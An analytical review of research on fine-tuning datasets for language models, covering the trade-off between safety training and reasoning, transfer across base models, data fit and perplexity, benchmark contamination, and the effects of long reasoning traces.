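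*Follow the Gradient* (2026) reduced the loss of safety by tracing it to particular training examples and removing them. For the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3, the success rate of attempts to obtain harmful responses fell from 47.7% to 37.0% on one test and from 43.0% to 36.3% on another. Removing random examples didn't help on the first test and barely changed the result on the second, so the choice of examples mattered. The filtered data also raised the IFEval score from 37.2 to 46.1, but random removal raised it to 45.2, so little of that gain came from choosing which examples to remove.

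### Whether safety data lowers reasoning scores

Huang and colleagues then tested the opposite effect. They trained each of the reasoning models for five epochs on 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. One, DirectRefusal, pairs harmful questions with a short, fixed passage of reasoning and an immediate refusal. The other, a sample from SafeChain, has long reasoning before each answer.

The loss of reasoning ability that results from safety training is called the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the model before safety training, with no tax if performance holds or improves. For s1.1-32B, one of the three models, the tax was large:

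| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

AIME and MATH500 contain competition maths problems, and GPQA contains PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. It also lowered GPQA scores by about 15 points for each of the other two models.

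SafeChain's harm to reasoning is less certain. It lowered the LIMO model's GPQA score by 8.1 points but DeepSeek's by only 1.0, and the ten-point drop on AIME amounts to three problems. Its safety benefit also varied, since the LIMO model gave slightly more harmful answers after SafeChain training than before. According to Huang and colleagues, the SafeChain paper had reported that its data could improve reasoning on some benchmarks.

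Much of the damage from DirectRefusal probably comes from the form of its responses. Training for five epochs on the same brief reasoning passage could teach a model to stop thinking early, which would hurt most on problems that need many steps. Comparing the length of the model's MATH500 responses before and after safety training would test this.

The near-zero rate of harmful answers is also ambiguous because Huang and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal. One of the questions they use to illustrate harmful behaviour asks for a Spanish swear word, which many people would think a model should answer.

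#### Evidence that the cost is avoidable

Huang and colleagues describe the trade-off as apparently unavoidable, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as inevitable. But Huang and colleagues tested only one training recipe. Its learning rate was five times the one Wang and colleagues used for models of about the same size, and Joshi and colleagues' results suggest that a lower rate might have preserved more of the old ability.

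A direct reply, *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025), also trained reasoning models on harmful questions paired with refusals. It found that LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did while keeping their reasoning ability close to the original. Because LoRA's add-on matrices limit how the weights can change, this result fits the idea that the loss of reasoning ability comes from unnecessary changes to the model.

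The source of the safety responses may matter too. SafeChain's responses came from a larger DeepSeek reasoning model, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this is why the dataset hurt DeepSeek's 32B model so little. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise argues that safety data unlike a model's own output gives a worse trade-off. This agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that forgetting increases as training moves a model's responses further from its original ones.

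*Tulu 3* (2024), a later training recipe in the same series as the Tülu study, provides the best evidence that safety data can be nearly free. Its mixture has about 939,000 prompts, of which roughly 111,000, or 12%, concern safety or other requests that a model shouldn't simply obey. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the full mixture and again without the safety data:

| Benchmark | Full mixture | Without safety data | Change |
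|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (six tests) | 93.1 | 74.7 | −18.4 |
| MMLU | 62.1 | 62.0 | −0.1 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 76.9 | +0.7 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 32.6 | +1.1 |
| BBH | 67.9 | 68.3 | +0.4 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 61.3 | 59.4 | −1.9 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 84.5 | −1.7 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 71.0 | −1.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 45.5 | −1.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 12.4 | 0.0 |
| Average of all twelve scores | 60.1 | 58.0 | −2.1 |

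When the safety data was removed, no score apart from safety moved by as much as two points. The maths scores rose slightly, but most of the others fell or stayed the same, which suggests that the safety data had not been lowering them much. The researchers conclude that safety is generally orthogonal to the other skills, meaning that the data for one has little effect on the other.

Unlike the 2023 study, *Tulu 3* includes safety in its average, but only as one of twelve equal parts, so the 18.4-point loss of safety lowers the average by just 1.5 points. A model can therefore have a higher average than another despite being much less safe. In the same paper, an 8B Llama 3 model trained on a rival dataset, RLHFlow SFT V2, averaged 56.0, compared with 48.3 for one trained on the older Tülu 2 mixture, but it scored 43.5 on safety, compared with 70.7. It also scored 56.0 on TruthfulQA, above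 Tülu 3's 46.8, so a high truthfulness score doesn't guarantee a high safety score.

*Tülu 3* and *Safety Tax* probably got different results because of what else the model was learning. In *Tülu 3*, the other 88% of the mixture kept training the model on maths, code and chat while it learned to refuse. In *Safety Tax*, every update came from a safety example, so nothing in the data maintained the model's reasoning. The tests also differ, since long chains of thought help on AIME, while much of the Tülu 3 suite needs only a few steps.

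Mixing may also help with over-refusal. Tülu 3's safety data includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and the researchers report that such contrasts helped stop their models from refusing safe requests. For the table above, the researchers removed all the safety data at once, so it doesn't isolate this effect. A more informative experiment would train two copies of a reasoning model on the same safety examples, one with the examples mixed into its reasoning data and the other with them in a separate final stage, and count each copy's refusals of harmless prompts.

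## Whether the pattern holds on newer base models

Two larger comparisons from 2025 ran the same kind of experiment as the Tülu study on newer base models. Harada and colleagues trained many base models on a few datasets, and *OpenDataArena* trained three base models on many datasets. In both comparisons, datasets still raise some scores and lower others, but which scores fall depends on the base model. On Qwen3, the newest model tested, the leading datasets cause few losses when scores are averaged by domain, although scores on some individual benchmarks still fall.

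### Ten datasets on ten base models

Harada and colleagues used twelve base models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters, developed mainly for English, Chinese or Japanese. They trained 1,070 models by varying the dataset, the number of examples, the number of epochs and the training method. The main results exclude two base models because of inconsistent test conditions. The central comparison pairs each of the remaining ten base models with each of ten datasets. Each of these 100 pairings was trained on 1,000 examples and tested on 12 benchmarks.

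Alpaca and UltraChat generally raised scores. Two maths datasets, MathInstruct and OpenMathInstruct, helped particularly on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. Magicoder, a programming dataset, raised code scores and helped on a wider range of other tests than the maths datasets did. LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples selected for quality, did less well than Alpaca or UltraChat.

FLAN, an earlier relative of Flan V2, lowered most scores. The main exception was Natural Questions, and FLAN's training data includes questions from that benchmark. In the Tülu results, by contrast, Flan V2 raised four of LLaMA 13B's five scores and gave the best result on MMLU. But Harada and colleagues used a version of FLAN whose prompts leave out the answer options, so their models were not trained to choose one. They also split FLAN into three narrow parts and trained on each separately. Their result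 is better evidence about training on short answers without options than about Flan V2 as a whole.

Datasets that raised MMLU also tended to raise its Japanese and Chinese counterparts, even though all the training data was in English. These tests are multiple choice, so a model can't lose points by answering in a full sentence. The result fits the suggestion that much of the TyDiQA loss in the Tülu study came from longer answers, although newer base models may also be better at other languages.

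#### What stays the same across models

For each base model, Harada and colleagues then calculated how closely the gains on each pair of benchmarks moved together across datasets, and how closely each pair of datasets agreed in their effects across benchmarks. The relationships between benchmarks were similar from one base model to another. For example, a dataset that helped with one maths test usually helped with the other. The relationships between datasets varied much more, and two datasets could have similar effects on one base model but conflicting effects on another.

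The first result depends partly on the choice of benchmarks. The twelve include MMLU in three languages, two maths tests and two programming tests, so some of the gains were bound to be correlated. The reported significance (p < 0.01) is probably overstated, because the 45 pairs of models compared in the test are all drawn from the same ten models.

The second result matters more in practice. If datasets A and B have the same effect on Llama, a developer can't assume they will also have the same effect on Qwen.

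### Perplexity and the fit between data and model

Harada and colleagues also looked for a property of a dataset that would predict its effect. The best they found was perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of N tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})\right)$$

In the earlier example, a model gave the three tokens of the response "Jupiter." probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The average loss per token is about 0.34, and the perplexity is e to that power, or about 1.4. On average, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 1.4 tokens. If every token had a probability of 0.1, the perplexity would be 10.

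Datasets with lower perplexity under the base model generally led to larger gains. Topic similarity was a much weaker predictor. Harada and colleagues measured how similar each dataset's text was to each benchmark's and found a correlation of 0.112 with the gains, which was not statistically significant and would explain about 1% of the variation.

Topic can still matter, since maths data clearly helped with maths. Perplexity gives a dataset one number per base model, so it may predict whether the dataset helps on average, but it can't predict whether the gains will be in maths or in code. The similarity measure was also crude, because two texts can use similar words and still call for different skills.

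#### Why fit might matter

*The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) argues that data should suit the model. A plausible reason is that familiar responses require smaller changes to the model, so training can teach it to answer requests without moving it far from its original behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues found that models forget more as they move further from that behaviour.

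Harada and colleagues offer a similar explanation based on the internal representations of one model, OLMo-7B. After training on Magicoder or on two of the FLAN parts, the model's representations of prompts from other datasets became harder to tell apart. The researchers suggest that this is how a model unlearns. However, Magicoder improved a wide range of scores, so making representations harder to tell apart can't be enough on its own to lower them.

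FLAN may also account for much of the link between perplexity and gains. It supplies three of the ten datasets, and its answers tend to be short. The first word of a bare answer is hard to predict, while a long explanation contains many easy tokens that lower its average perplexity. The FLAN datasets could therefore have both high perplexity and poor scores mainly because their answers are short, rather than because the text is unfamiliar to the model. Recalculating the correlation without them would test this.

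The benefit of low perplexity must also have a limit. If a model already gave every response token a probability of 1, the loss would be zero and training would teach it nothing.

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for harder data in *Closing the Data Loop*, a follow-up to *OpenDataArena*. They selected 100,000 maths problems in several ways and trained Qwen2.5-7B on each selection. The model averaged 37.2 on four maths tests after training on randomly selected problems, and 44.7 after training on problems that the related model Qwen3-8B had failed in all four attempts. Another method, closer to a measure of fit, scored each example by how much the question raised the probability of its answer. It gave an average of 31.9, worse than random selection.

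By contrast, Han and Huang (2026) found in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* that harder examples tended to help less. They measured how much each example, when placed in the prompt, helped a model follow related instructions.

These findings can all be true, because a problem can be hard to solve even when each step of its written solution is easy to follow. The amount of training also differs. A dataset of 1,000 examples may mostly draw out abilities the model already has, which familiar text would suit, while 100,000 worked solutions leave more room to teach a new skill. A better test would vary question difficulty and response perplexity separately.

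### Whether a good dataset stays good

*OpenDataArena* reports more than 600 training runs on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, with 22 benchmarks grouped by domain. Its team took 23 datasets and compared their rankings on the two Qwen models, using Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here n is the number of datasets and dᵢ is the difference between dataset i's two ranks. A dataset that comes 1st on one model and 20th on the other adds 19², or 361, to the sum.

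| Domain | Rank correlation between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 |
|---|---|
| Maths | 0.90 |
| Science | 0.35 |
| Code | 0.28 |
| General | −0.32 |
| Overall | 0.44 |

The six best datasets for maths on Qwen2.5 are also the six best on Qwen3, in the same order. The team concludes that good maths data helps regardless of the model version.

The results for the other three domains (science, code and general tasks) are much less certain. With 23 datasets, a rank correlation is significant at the 5% level only if it is above about 0.41 or below about -0.41, and none of these three correlations is. They show that a dataset's rank on Qwen2.5 is a poor guide to its rank on Qwen3, but they don't establish that datasets that are good for general tasks on one model are bad for them on the other.

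The choice of datasets probably lowers these correlations. Gao and colleagues restricted this part of their analysis to datasets that ranked near the top in at least one domain, and datasets with close scores can easily change rank. In the general domain on Qwen2.5, for example, they list five leading datasets with scores from only 61.1 to 62.9. Adding datasets that do badly on every model would make the rankings look more stable.

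#### Training settings may explain some of the changes

Some changes in rank are very large. Each cell below gives a dataset's rank on Qwen2.5, then on Qwen3. AM-Thinking has separate maths and code parts.

| Dataset | Maths | Code | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM-Thinking, maths part | 1 → 1 | 19 → 9 | 13 → 2 |
| AM-Thinking, code part | 9 → 7 | 1 → 1 | 22 → 4 |
| MiroMind-M1 | 3 → 3 | 22 → 11 | 19 → 5 |
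| math-gpt-4o | 12 → 17 | 5 → 16 | 1 → 20 |
| Tulu 3 personas | 13 → 20 | 7 → 22 | 3 → 22 |
| Magpie-Reasoning-v1 | 21 → 23 | 4 → 17 | 4 → 19 |

The first three datasets consist of long reasoning traces and rise or stay level in every column. The last three have more ordinary responses and fall in every column.

The team suggests that Qwen3 had already learned common instruction-following patterns, so it had little left to learn from ordinary data. The learning rate is another possible explanation. On Qwen2.5, the team used the higher of its two learning rates only for long reasoning traces. For Qwen3, *OpenDataArena* lists only the higher rate, although it also describes the settings for the two models as identical. If the team used the higher rate to train Qwen3 on ordinary datasets, the rate for those datasets was ten times higher than on Qwen2.5, while the rate for reasoning datasets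 stayed the same. Joshi and colleagues' results suggest that such an increase could cause unnecessary forgetting.

The negative correlation for general tasks is weak evidence about the data itself. Retraining Qwen3 on math-gpt-4o at the lower rate would help show whether the data causes it.

#### How this fits with Harada and colleagues' results

Harada and colleagues found that relationships between datasets vary across models, while *OpenDataArena* found a nearly fixed ranking for maths. These results are compatible because two datasets can keep the same order on maths tests while their effects on code or chat differ from model to model. Harada and colleagues also found that maths data helps with maths across models, so the studies agree where they overlap. Both suggest that a dataset's effect on the skill it targets is easier to predict than its side effects.

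### Gains and losses by domain

Gao and colleagues published leaderboard scores for individual datasets in January 2026. The table shows gains over the base model, calculated from those scores, for the public datasets with the highest overall averages in their list. The list has no Qwen3 result for OpenThoughts3.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5: general | Maths | Code | Reasoning | Qwen3: general | Maths | Code | Reasoning |
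|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiroMind-M1 | +0.6 | +31.2 | −23.8 | +8.8 | +5.8 | +26.0 | +11.2 | +15.2 |
| Light-R1 | +4.1 | +24.6 | −11.3 | +9.2 | +6.2 | +20.6 | +6.6 | +13.0 |
| AM-Thinking, maths part | +6.3 | +37.6 | −10.6 | +2.1 | +7.2 | +28.5 | +7.1 | +12.6 |
| AM-Thinking, code part | −1.5 | +12.5 | +18.6 | +1.7 | +6.1 | +13.7 | +23.4 | +8.7 |
| SYNTHETIC-2 | −0.1 | +30.0 | −10.0 | +16.2 | +0.8 | +24.2 | +3.7 | +16.0 |
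| OmniThought | −4.3 | +31.4 | −2.5 | +14.5 | −2.9 | +27.1 | +15.7 | +15.4 |
| OpenThoughts3 | −5.9 | +32.0 | +16.9 | +11.6 | – | – | – | – |
| LIMO | +9.3 | +4.2 | +7.8 | +11.1 | +3.0 | −5.2 | +0.3 | +3.5 |

On Qwen2.5, seven of the eight datasets lower the score in at least one domain. MiroMind-M1 has the most extreme effect, raising maths by 31 points and cutting code by almost 24, from 50.1 to 26.3. On Qwen3, only two of the seven datasets lower the score in any domain, and MiroMind-M1 raises code by 11 points. These datasets were listed for their high averages, so less successful ones may well cause more damage.

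Training settings probably don't explain this difference, because most of these datasets consist of long reasoning traces, and the team lists the same settings for those on both models. But in the tests, Qwen2.5 always chose the most probable next token, while Qwen3 sampled with some randomness. A model that writes long reasoning can get stuck in a loop when it always takes the most probable token, so some of Qwen2.5's code losses may come from how the team ran the tests. Testing both models with the same sampling settings would be an easy way to check.

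*OpenDataArena* treats AM-Thinking as one dataset that ranks first in maths and third in code on Qwen2.5, and suggests that the structure of code may reinforce mathematical reasoning. In the table, the two high scores come from separate parts of the dataset. Training on the code part raises the maths score by 12.5 points, which gives the suggestion some support. But training on the maths part lowers the code score by 10.6 points, so the benefit goes only from code to maths on that model.

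Strong maths data also narrows the gap between base models. According to *OpenDataArena*, AM-Thinking raised Llama 3.1 8B's maths average by 58.5 points to 74.5, and Qwen2.5's by 37.7 points to 77.4. This reduced the gap between the two models from more than 20 points to about 3.

Older datasets are less useful on newer models. *OpenDataArena* reports that Qwen2.5 averaged around 35 in maths when tuned on datasets released in 2023, compared with about 56 for datasets from the third quarter of 2025. The untuned model scores 39.8 on the leaderboard's maths tests. If the averages use the same tests, the typical instruction dataset from 2023 makes Qwen2.5 worse at maths.

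#### Gains that come from a low base score

Some of the gains on Qwen3 are smaller than they look. HumanEval+ uses the same programming problems as HumanEval but checks each program with more tests, so a model should score somewhat lower on it. Untuned Qwen3 scores 82.9 on HumanEval and only 34.2 on HumanEval+. After training on MiroMind-M1, it scores 82.3 and 71.3. Better programming is unlikely to double the second score while leaving the first almost unchanged. The base model probably wrote its HumanEval+ answers in a form the test didn't handle well.

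Most of MiroMind-M1's code gain on Qwen3 comes from this one benchmark. The average gain is 11.2 points across all four code tests, but only 2.7 across the other three. On those three, MiroMind-M1 still improves Qwen3's code scores slightly, whereas it lowers Qwen2.5's.

The reasoning average has a similar problem. Untuned Qwen3 scores 37.3 on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, and tuning on the leading datasets raises its score above 90. The untuned model already scores 78.1 on the harder BBH, so it probably contained the knowledge to answer many of the ARC-Challenge questions before tuning.

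#### Losses that an average hides

Domain averages can also hide losses. Gao and colleagues list the five leading public datasets for reasoning on each Qwen model. All ten results on CaLM, a test of causal reasoning, are 0.6 to 15.5 points below the base model's score. SYNTHETIC-2 has the best reasoning average of the five on Qwen3, yet it lowers the CaLM score from 48.9 to 34.0.

The same thing happens in the general domain. Training Qwen3 on the maths part of AM-Thinking raises its score on DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, from 71.5 to 93.3, but lowers its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, from 45.9 to 38.7. The general average still rises by 7.2 points.

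### LIMO and the amount of data

LIMO contains only 817 maths problems with detailed solutions. *OpenDataArena* reports that training on it lowered maths scores on Llama 3.1 8B, and suggests that a weak base model needs more repetition than a strong one, which can learn from a few examples. The Qwen3 results don't fit that explanation, because Qwen3 is the strongest of the three base models and LIMO still lowered its maths average from 51.2 to 46.0.

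Even the gain on Qwen2.5 depends on which tests are averaged. LIMO raised the average of the leaderboard's five maths tests by 4.2 points. Gao and colleagues also report a nine-test average that adds four contests from 2025, and LIMO lowered that average from 26.2 to 25.2. It greatly improved scores on the easier problems in GSM8K and MATH-500 but lowered most scores on harder ones.

The fixed training recipe may be partly responsible. With three epochs and 32 sequences per update, LIMO's 817 examples allow fewer than 80 updates, while a dataset of 500,000 examples allows thousands. So few updates may be enough to change how the model lays out a solution without making it better at long ones. Training for more epochs on LIMO alone would test this.

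The two studies seem to disagree about whether more data helps. Harada and colleagues found no consistent advantage for 20,000 examples over 1,000, while *OpenDataArena* concludes that very small datasets usually fall short of the best scores. Harada and colleagues compared samples of the same datasets on three base models, which isolates the effect of size fairly well for ordinary instruction data. The large datasets that lead the *OpenDataArena* rankings also have newer and longer responses, so we can't attribute their high scores to size alone. Light-R1, with 79,000 examples, does far better on the nine maths tests than the maths part of MegaScience, which has 414,000 (47.0 against 34.2 on Qwen2.5).

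### Response length

*OpenDataArena* found that a dataset's average response length has a correlation of 0.81 with maths scores and −0.29 with code scores. It concludes that long explanations help a model learn maths and that programming data should be concise.

The first conclusion doesn't follow directly, because response length varies along with too many other factors. The datasets with the longest responses are mostly recent, come from strong reasoning models and contain a lot of maths. On Qwen2.5, training on them also used a higher learning rate and a longer limit per example. Any of these differences could raise maths scores. A fairer test would shorten the responses to the same problems while keeping the solutions correct.

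The conclusion about code is weaker still. OpenThoughts3's responses average more than 14,000 tokens, yet it raised Qwen2.5's code score from 50.1 to 67.0, one of the best results on the leaderboard. The negative correlation may arise because many datasets with long responses are about maths, and several of those lowered Qwen2.5's code score. If so, the correlation reflects the subject of the responses more than their length. Calculating it among programming datasets alone would separate the effect of length from that of subject.

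Harada and colleagues found only a modest relationship between length and gains. Their datasets averaged between about 22 and 397 words per example, much shorter than the examples in OpenThoughts3, so their result doesn't rule out a large effect from reasoning traces that are many times longer.

### Chat and safety

The *OpenDataArena* suite contains no safety benchmark and no chat test scored by a model judge. Harada and colleagues included two model-judged chat tests but no tests of refusals or toxicity, so neither comparison can show whether the safety differences in the Tülu study persist on newer base models.

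Li, Du and colleagues (2025) provide some of the missing chat results in *Infinity Instruct*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on six existing open datasets. The table gives each model's gains over the base model and its AlpacaEval 2.0 score.

| Dataset | MATH | GSM8K | MBPP (code) | MMLU | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | −3.2 | +2.6 | +3.0 | +6.5 | 11.4 |
| LMSYS-Chat | −0.9 | −20.7 | −1.5 | +0.9 | 4.2 |
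| Evol-Instruct | +8.7 | +3.9 | −2.1 | +15.7 | 2.0 |
| UltraChat | +1.6 | +9.3 | −0.9 | +16.1 | 7.6 |
| Magpie-Pro | +8.2 | +18.6 | +5.1 | +15.8 | 28.0 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | −3.5 | +23.3 | +3.9 | +15.4 | 13.1 |

The ranking of datasets still depends heavily on the test. Evol-Instruct gives the largest gain on MATH but the lowest chat score. WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, lowers the MATH score but gives a chat score more than five times Evol-Instruct's. OpenHermes gives the largest gain on GSM8K and the largest loss on MATH, although both are maths tests.

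Magpie-Pro is an exception to the trade-off. It has by far the best chat score of the six and raises every benchmark score in the table. Feuer and colleagues had found that Magpie data scored well with a model judge and poorly on safety, so Magpie-Pro might have looked less impressive if the table had included safety.

Four of the datasets raise MMLU from a base score of 49.3 to between 64.7 and 65.4. The datasets are very different, so their similar scores fit the earlier evidence that practice on MMLU mainly draws out knowledge the model already has.

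Li and colleagues also report scores for their own dataset on Llama 3.1, but four of the six are identical to their scores for a Mistral model. This suggests a copying error, so the table above leaves that row out. The scores for the other datasets have no such obvious fault, but independent repeats would make them more reliable.

### Benchmark questions in the training data

Some of the gains on newer models may come from contamination. *OpenDataArena* traced the sources of 70 leading datasets. Language models read the datasets' documentation, papers and code repositories, and people checked doubtful links. The resulting map connects 411 datasets through 941 links.

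The team found benchmarks among the training sources. Big-Math-RL-Verified draws on Omni-MATH, and DeepCoder-Preview includes LiveCodeBench v5. Both benchmarks are in the *OpenDataArena* suite. Other developers build on such datasets and can unknowingly copy test questions into their own.

The map also shows that the datasets are closely related, with MATH appearing as a source 16 times and GSM8K 13 times. Using their official training portions isn't contamination, but this shared practice may be one reason maths rankings are so stable across models.

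Contamination is unlikely to explain all of the maths gains. Training Qwen2.5 on the maths part of AM-Thinking raised its 2025 AIME score from 6.7 to 50.0. Those questions had less time than older ones to spread into training data, although a dataset released later in 2025 could still contain them.

The map records which datasets used others as sources, but not which test questions survived the filtering or whether a model memorised them, so it doesn't show how much contamination changes the rankings. Measuring that effect would require searching each training set for the test questions, removing the matches and training again. Gao and colleagues searched for overlapping text when they built their own datasets, but the older datasets' leaderboard scores come from the original versions.

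## Datasets of long reasoning traces

The datasets that lead the maths rankings on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 mostly date from 2025. Unlike any of the twelve datasets in the Tülu study, they contain responses that begin with a reasoning trace, in which a model tries an approach, checks its work and often starts again. Special markers separate the trace from the short answer that follows. Once models such as QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 showed users their reasoning, developers could collect the traces and train smaller models on them.

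OpenThoughts3 has 1.2 million examples, and its responses average more than 14,000 tokens, about 40 times the average in ShareGPT. The responses total roughly 17 billion tokens, nearly all of them in the reasoning rather than the final answers. About 71% of the examples are maths, 21% code and 8% science.

### How OpenThoughts chose its data

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments to build their dataset. In each, they changed one step of the data pipeline, generated 31,600 examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. They removed training examples that closely resembled the test questions and tested each model on three maths, three code and two science benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is already instruction-tuned, so the results show how the data changes a chat model, not how much it improves a base model.

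The researchers first varied the source of the questions. DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the responses at this stage, so only the questions differed. The table shows the two sources they single out in each domain. The first row gives averages calculated from the starting model's scores on the same benchmarks.

| Source of questions | Code | Maths | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 17.3 | 46.3 | 29.3 |
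| Code-golf puzzles from StackExchange | 25.3 | 50.9 | 40.7 |
| OpenCodeReasoning | 27.5 | 47.9 | 40.7 |
| OpenMath-2-Math | 12.4 | 58.8 | 45.6 |
| NuminaMath | 11.4 | 58.5 | 45.0 |
| Physics questions from StackExchange | 11.9 | 50.9 | 43.2 |
| Organic chemistry textbooks | 8.4 | 52.1 | 45.3 |

Code questions raised the average in all three domains. Maths questions raised science scores as much as science questions did, but both lowered the code score by 4.9 to 8.9 points.

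Some later choices improved scores in all three domains. Drawing code questions from the best two sources instead of the best sixteen raised the code score from 20.8 to 27.3, maths from 50.1 to 54.7 and science from 39.1 to 42.1. Choosing harder maths questions also helped. The researchers had a model answer each maths question and kept the questions with the longest responses, which raised the maths score from 58.8 to 66.0, science from 45.6 to 48.6 and code by one point.

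Other choices helped one domain at another's cost. These rows all use maths questions:

| Responses to the maths questions | Code | Maths | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| By DeepSeek-R1, chosen at random | 14.9 | 64.8 | 46.7 |
| By DeepSeek-R1, checked by a GPT model | 13.1 | 61.4 | 48.3 |
| By DeepSeek-R1, without long paragraphs | 5.7 | 64.5 | 46.8 |
| By QwQ-32B | 10.9 | 71.6 | 53.2 |
| By Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 7.1 | 49.0 | 38.2 |

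QwQ-32B was a better teacher (the model that writes the training responses) than DeepSeek-R1 for maths and science, even though DeepSeek-R1 scores higher on several of the benchmarks. But the student model trained on QwQ-32B's maths responses scored four points lower on code. Filtering responses by checking their answers didn't help, so Guha and colleagues dropped it from the recipe.

The strangest row is the one without long paragraphs, where filtering left the maths and science scores largely unchanged but lowered the code score by more than nine points. Using Phi-4 as the teacher for code questions had a similar effect. The student's code score fell to 0.5, while its maths score rose above the starting model's. It is more likely that the student stopped presenting programs in the form the tests expect, usually a marked code block at the end of the response, than that it forgot nearly all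 its programming while getting better at maths.

The full dataset avoids the loss in code. The model trained on it, OpenThinker3-7B, improved on 11 of 12 benchmarks, including AIME 2024 (15.0 to 69.0), LiveCodeBench (36.2 to 64.5) and GPQA Diamond (24.6 to 53.7). Those 11 include three of the four tests the researchers held back until the recipe was final. On the fourth, a set of multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the score fell by 2.5 points, which could be chance. All twelve benchmarks test the ability to solve hard problems, and none measures chat or instruction following.

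### Effects on skills outside the data

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) tested more than 20 reasoning models on a wider set of tasks. OpenThinker3-7B scored 41.4 on IFEval, while the model it was fine-tuned from scored 80.0.

Finished models differ in many ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on Qwen3-32B's responses to 47,000 maths problems, keeping only responses with correct final answers. One model was trained on responses with long reasoning and another on responses without it. They trained a third on the same problems with reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct answer.

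| Benchmark | Base | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, no long reasoning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |
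| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning on maths raised scores on science and planning but lowered them on code and on all four tests that need little reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised every score in the table. Huan and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning often makes models forget general abilities. They also found that it shifted the model's output much further from the base model's than reinforcement learning did, which fits Shenfeld and colleagues' account of forgetting. However, the supervised runs used a learning rate 50 times that of the reinforcement-learning run, so the method wasn't the only difference.

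To compare models, Huan and colleagues define a transferability index. For a group g of benchmarks, they average the relative gains and divide by the same average for maths:

$$\Delta R_g = \frac{1}{|B_g|}\sum_{b \in B_g} \frac{S(\text{tuned},b) - S(\text{base},b)}{S(\text{base},b)}, \qquad \mathrm{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{maths}}}$$

The index is misleading because it divides the average loss by the gain in maths. The long-reasoning model lost an average of 65% on the four tests that need little reasoning and gained 157% in maths, so its index is −41. The other supervised model lost 45% on those four tests but gained just 18% in maths, so its index is −250. The scores themselves are a safer guide, since the index makes the model that lost less look six times worse.

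A dataset's effect also depends on the size of the model. In Huan and colleagues' tests, training on s1.1, which has only about 1,000 examples, lowered a 7B model's LiveCodeBench score from 32.9 to 10.7 but raised a 32B model's from 49.0 to 58.2. Both models lost more than 25 points on IFEval, which tests instruction following. LIMO, which is about as small, raised a 32B model's AIME 2024 score by 40 points and lowered its IFEval score by only 3.2, so a large gain in maths doesn't require a large loss in instruction following.

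### How much of the loss is real

Several of Huan and colleagues' scores are too low, or too regular, to measure ability. In HaluEval, a model judges whether a piece of text contains false information, so guessing would be right about half the time. A model that scores 2.3% either gives no verdict or gives one that the script can't find.

MC-TACO tests whether a model can judge if a proposed answer is plausible. Two unrelated reasoning models, OpenThinker3-7B and DeepSeek's 7B distilled model, both score exactly 33.9. The released Qwen3-14B in its reasoning mode and the model trained without long reasoning both score exactly 66.1. The two scores add up to 100, as they would if some models always answered yes and others always answered no. The base model scores 67.7, barely above the higher of the two, so the fall to 38.2 after training on long reasoning may mean little more than a switch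 from one default answer to the other.

The released Qwen3-14B provides further evidence because users can turn its reasoning on or off without changing the weights:

| Benchmark | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.0 | 27.3 |
| IFEval | 42.9 | 90.5 |
| HaluEval | 5.5 | 70.7 |
| CoQA | 2.6 | 44.1 |

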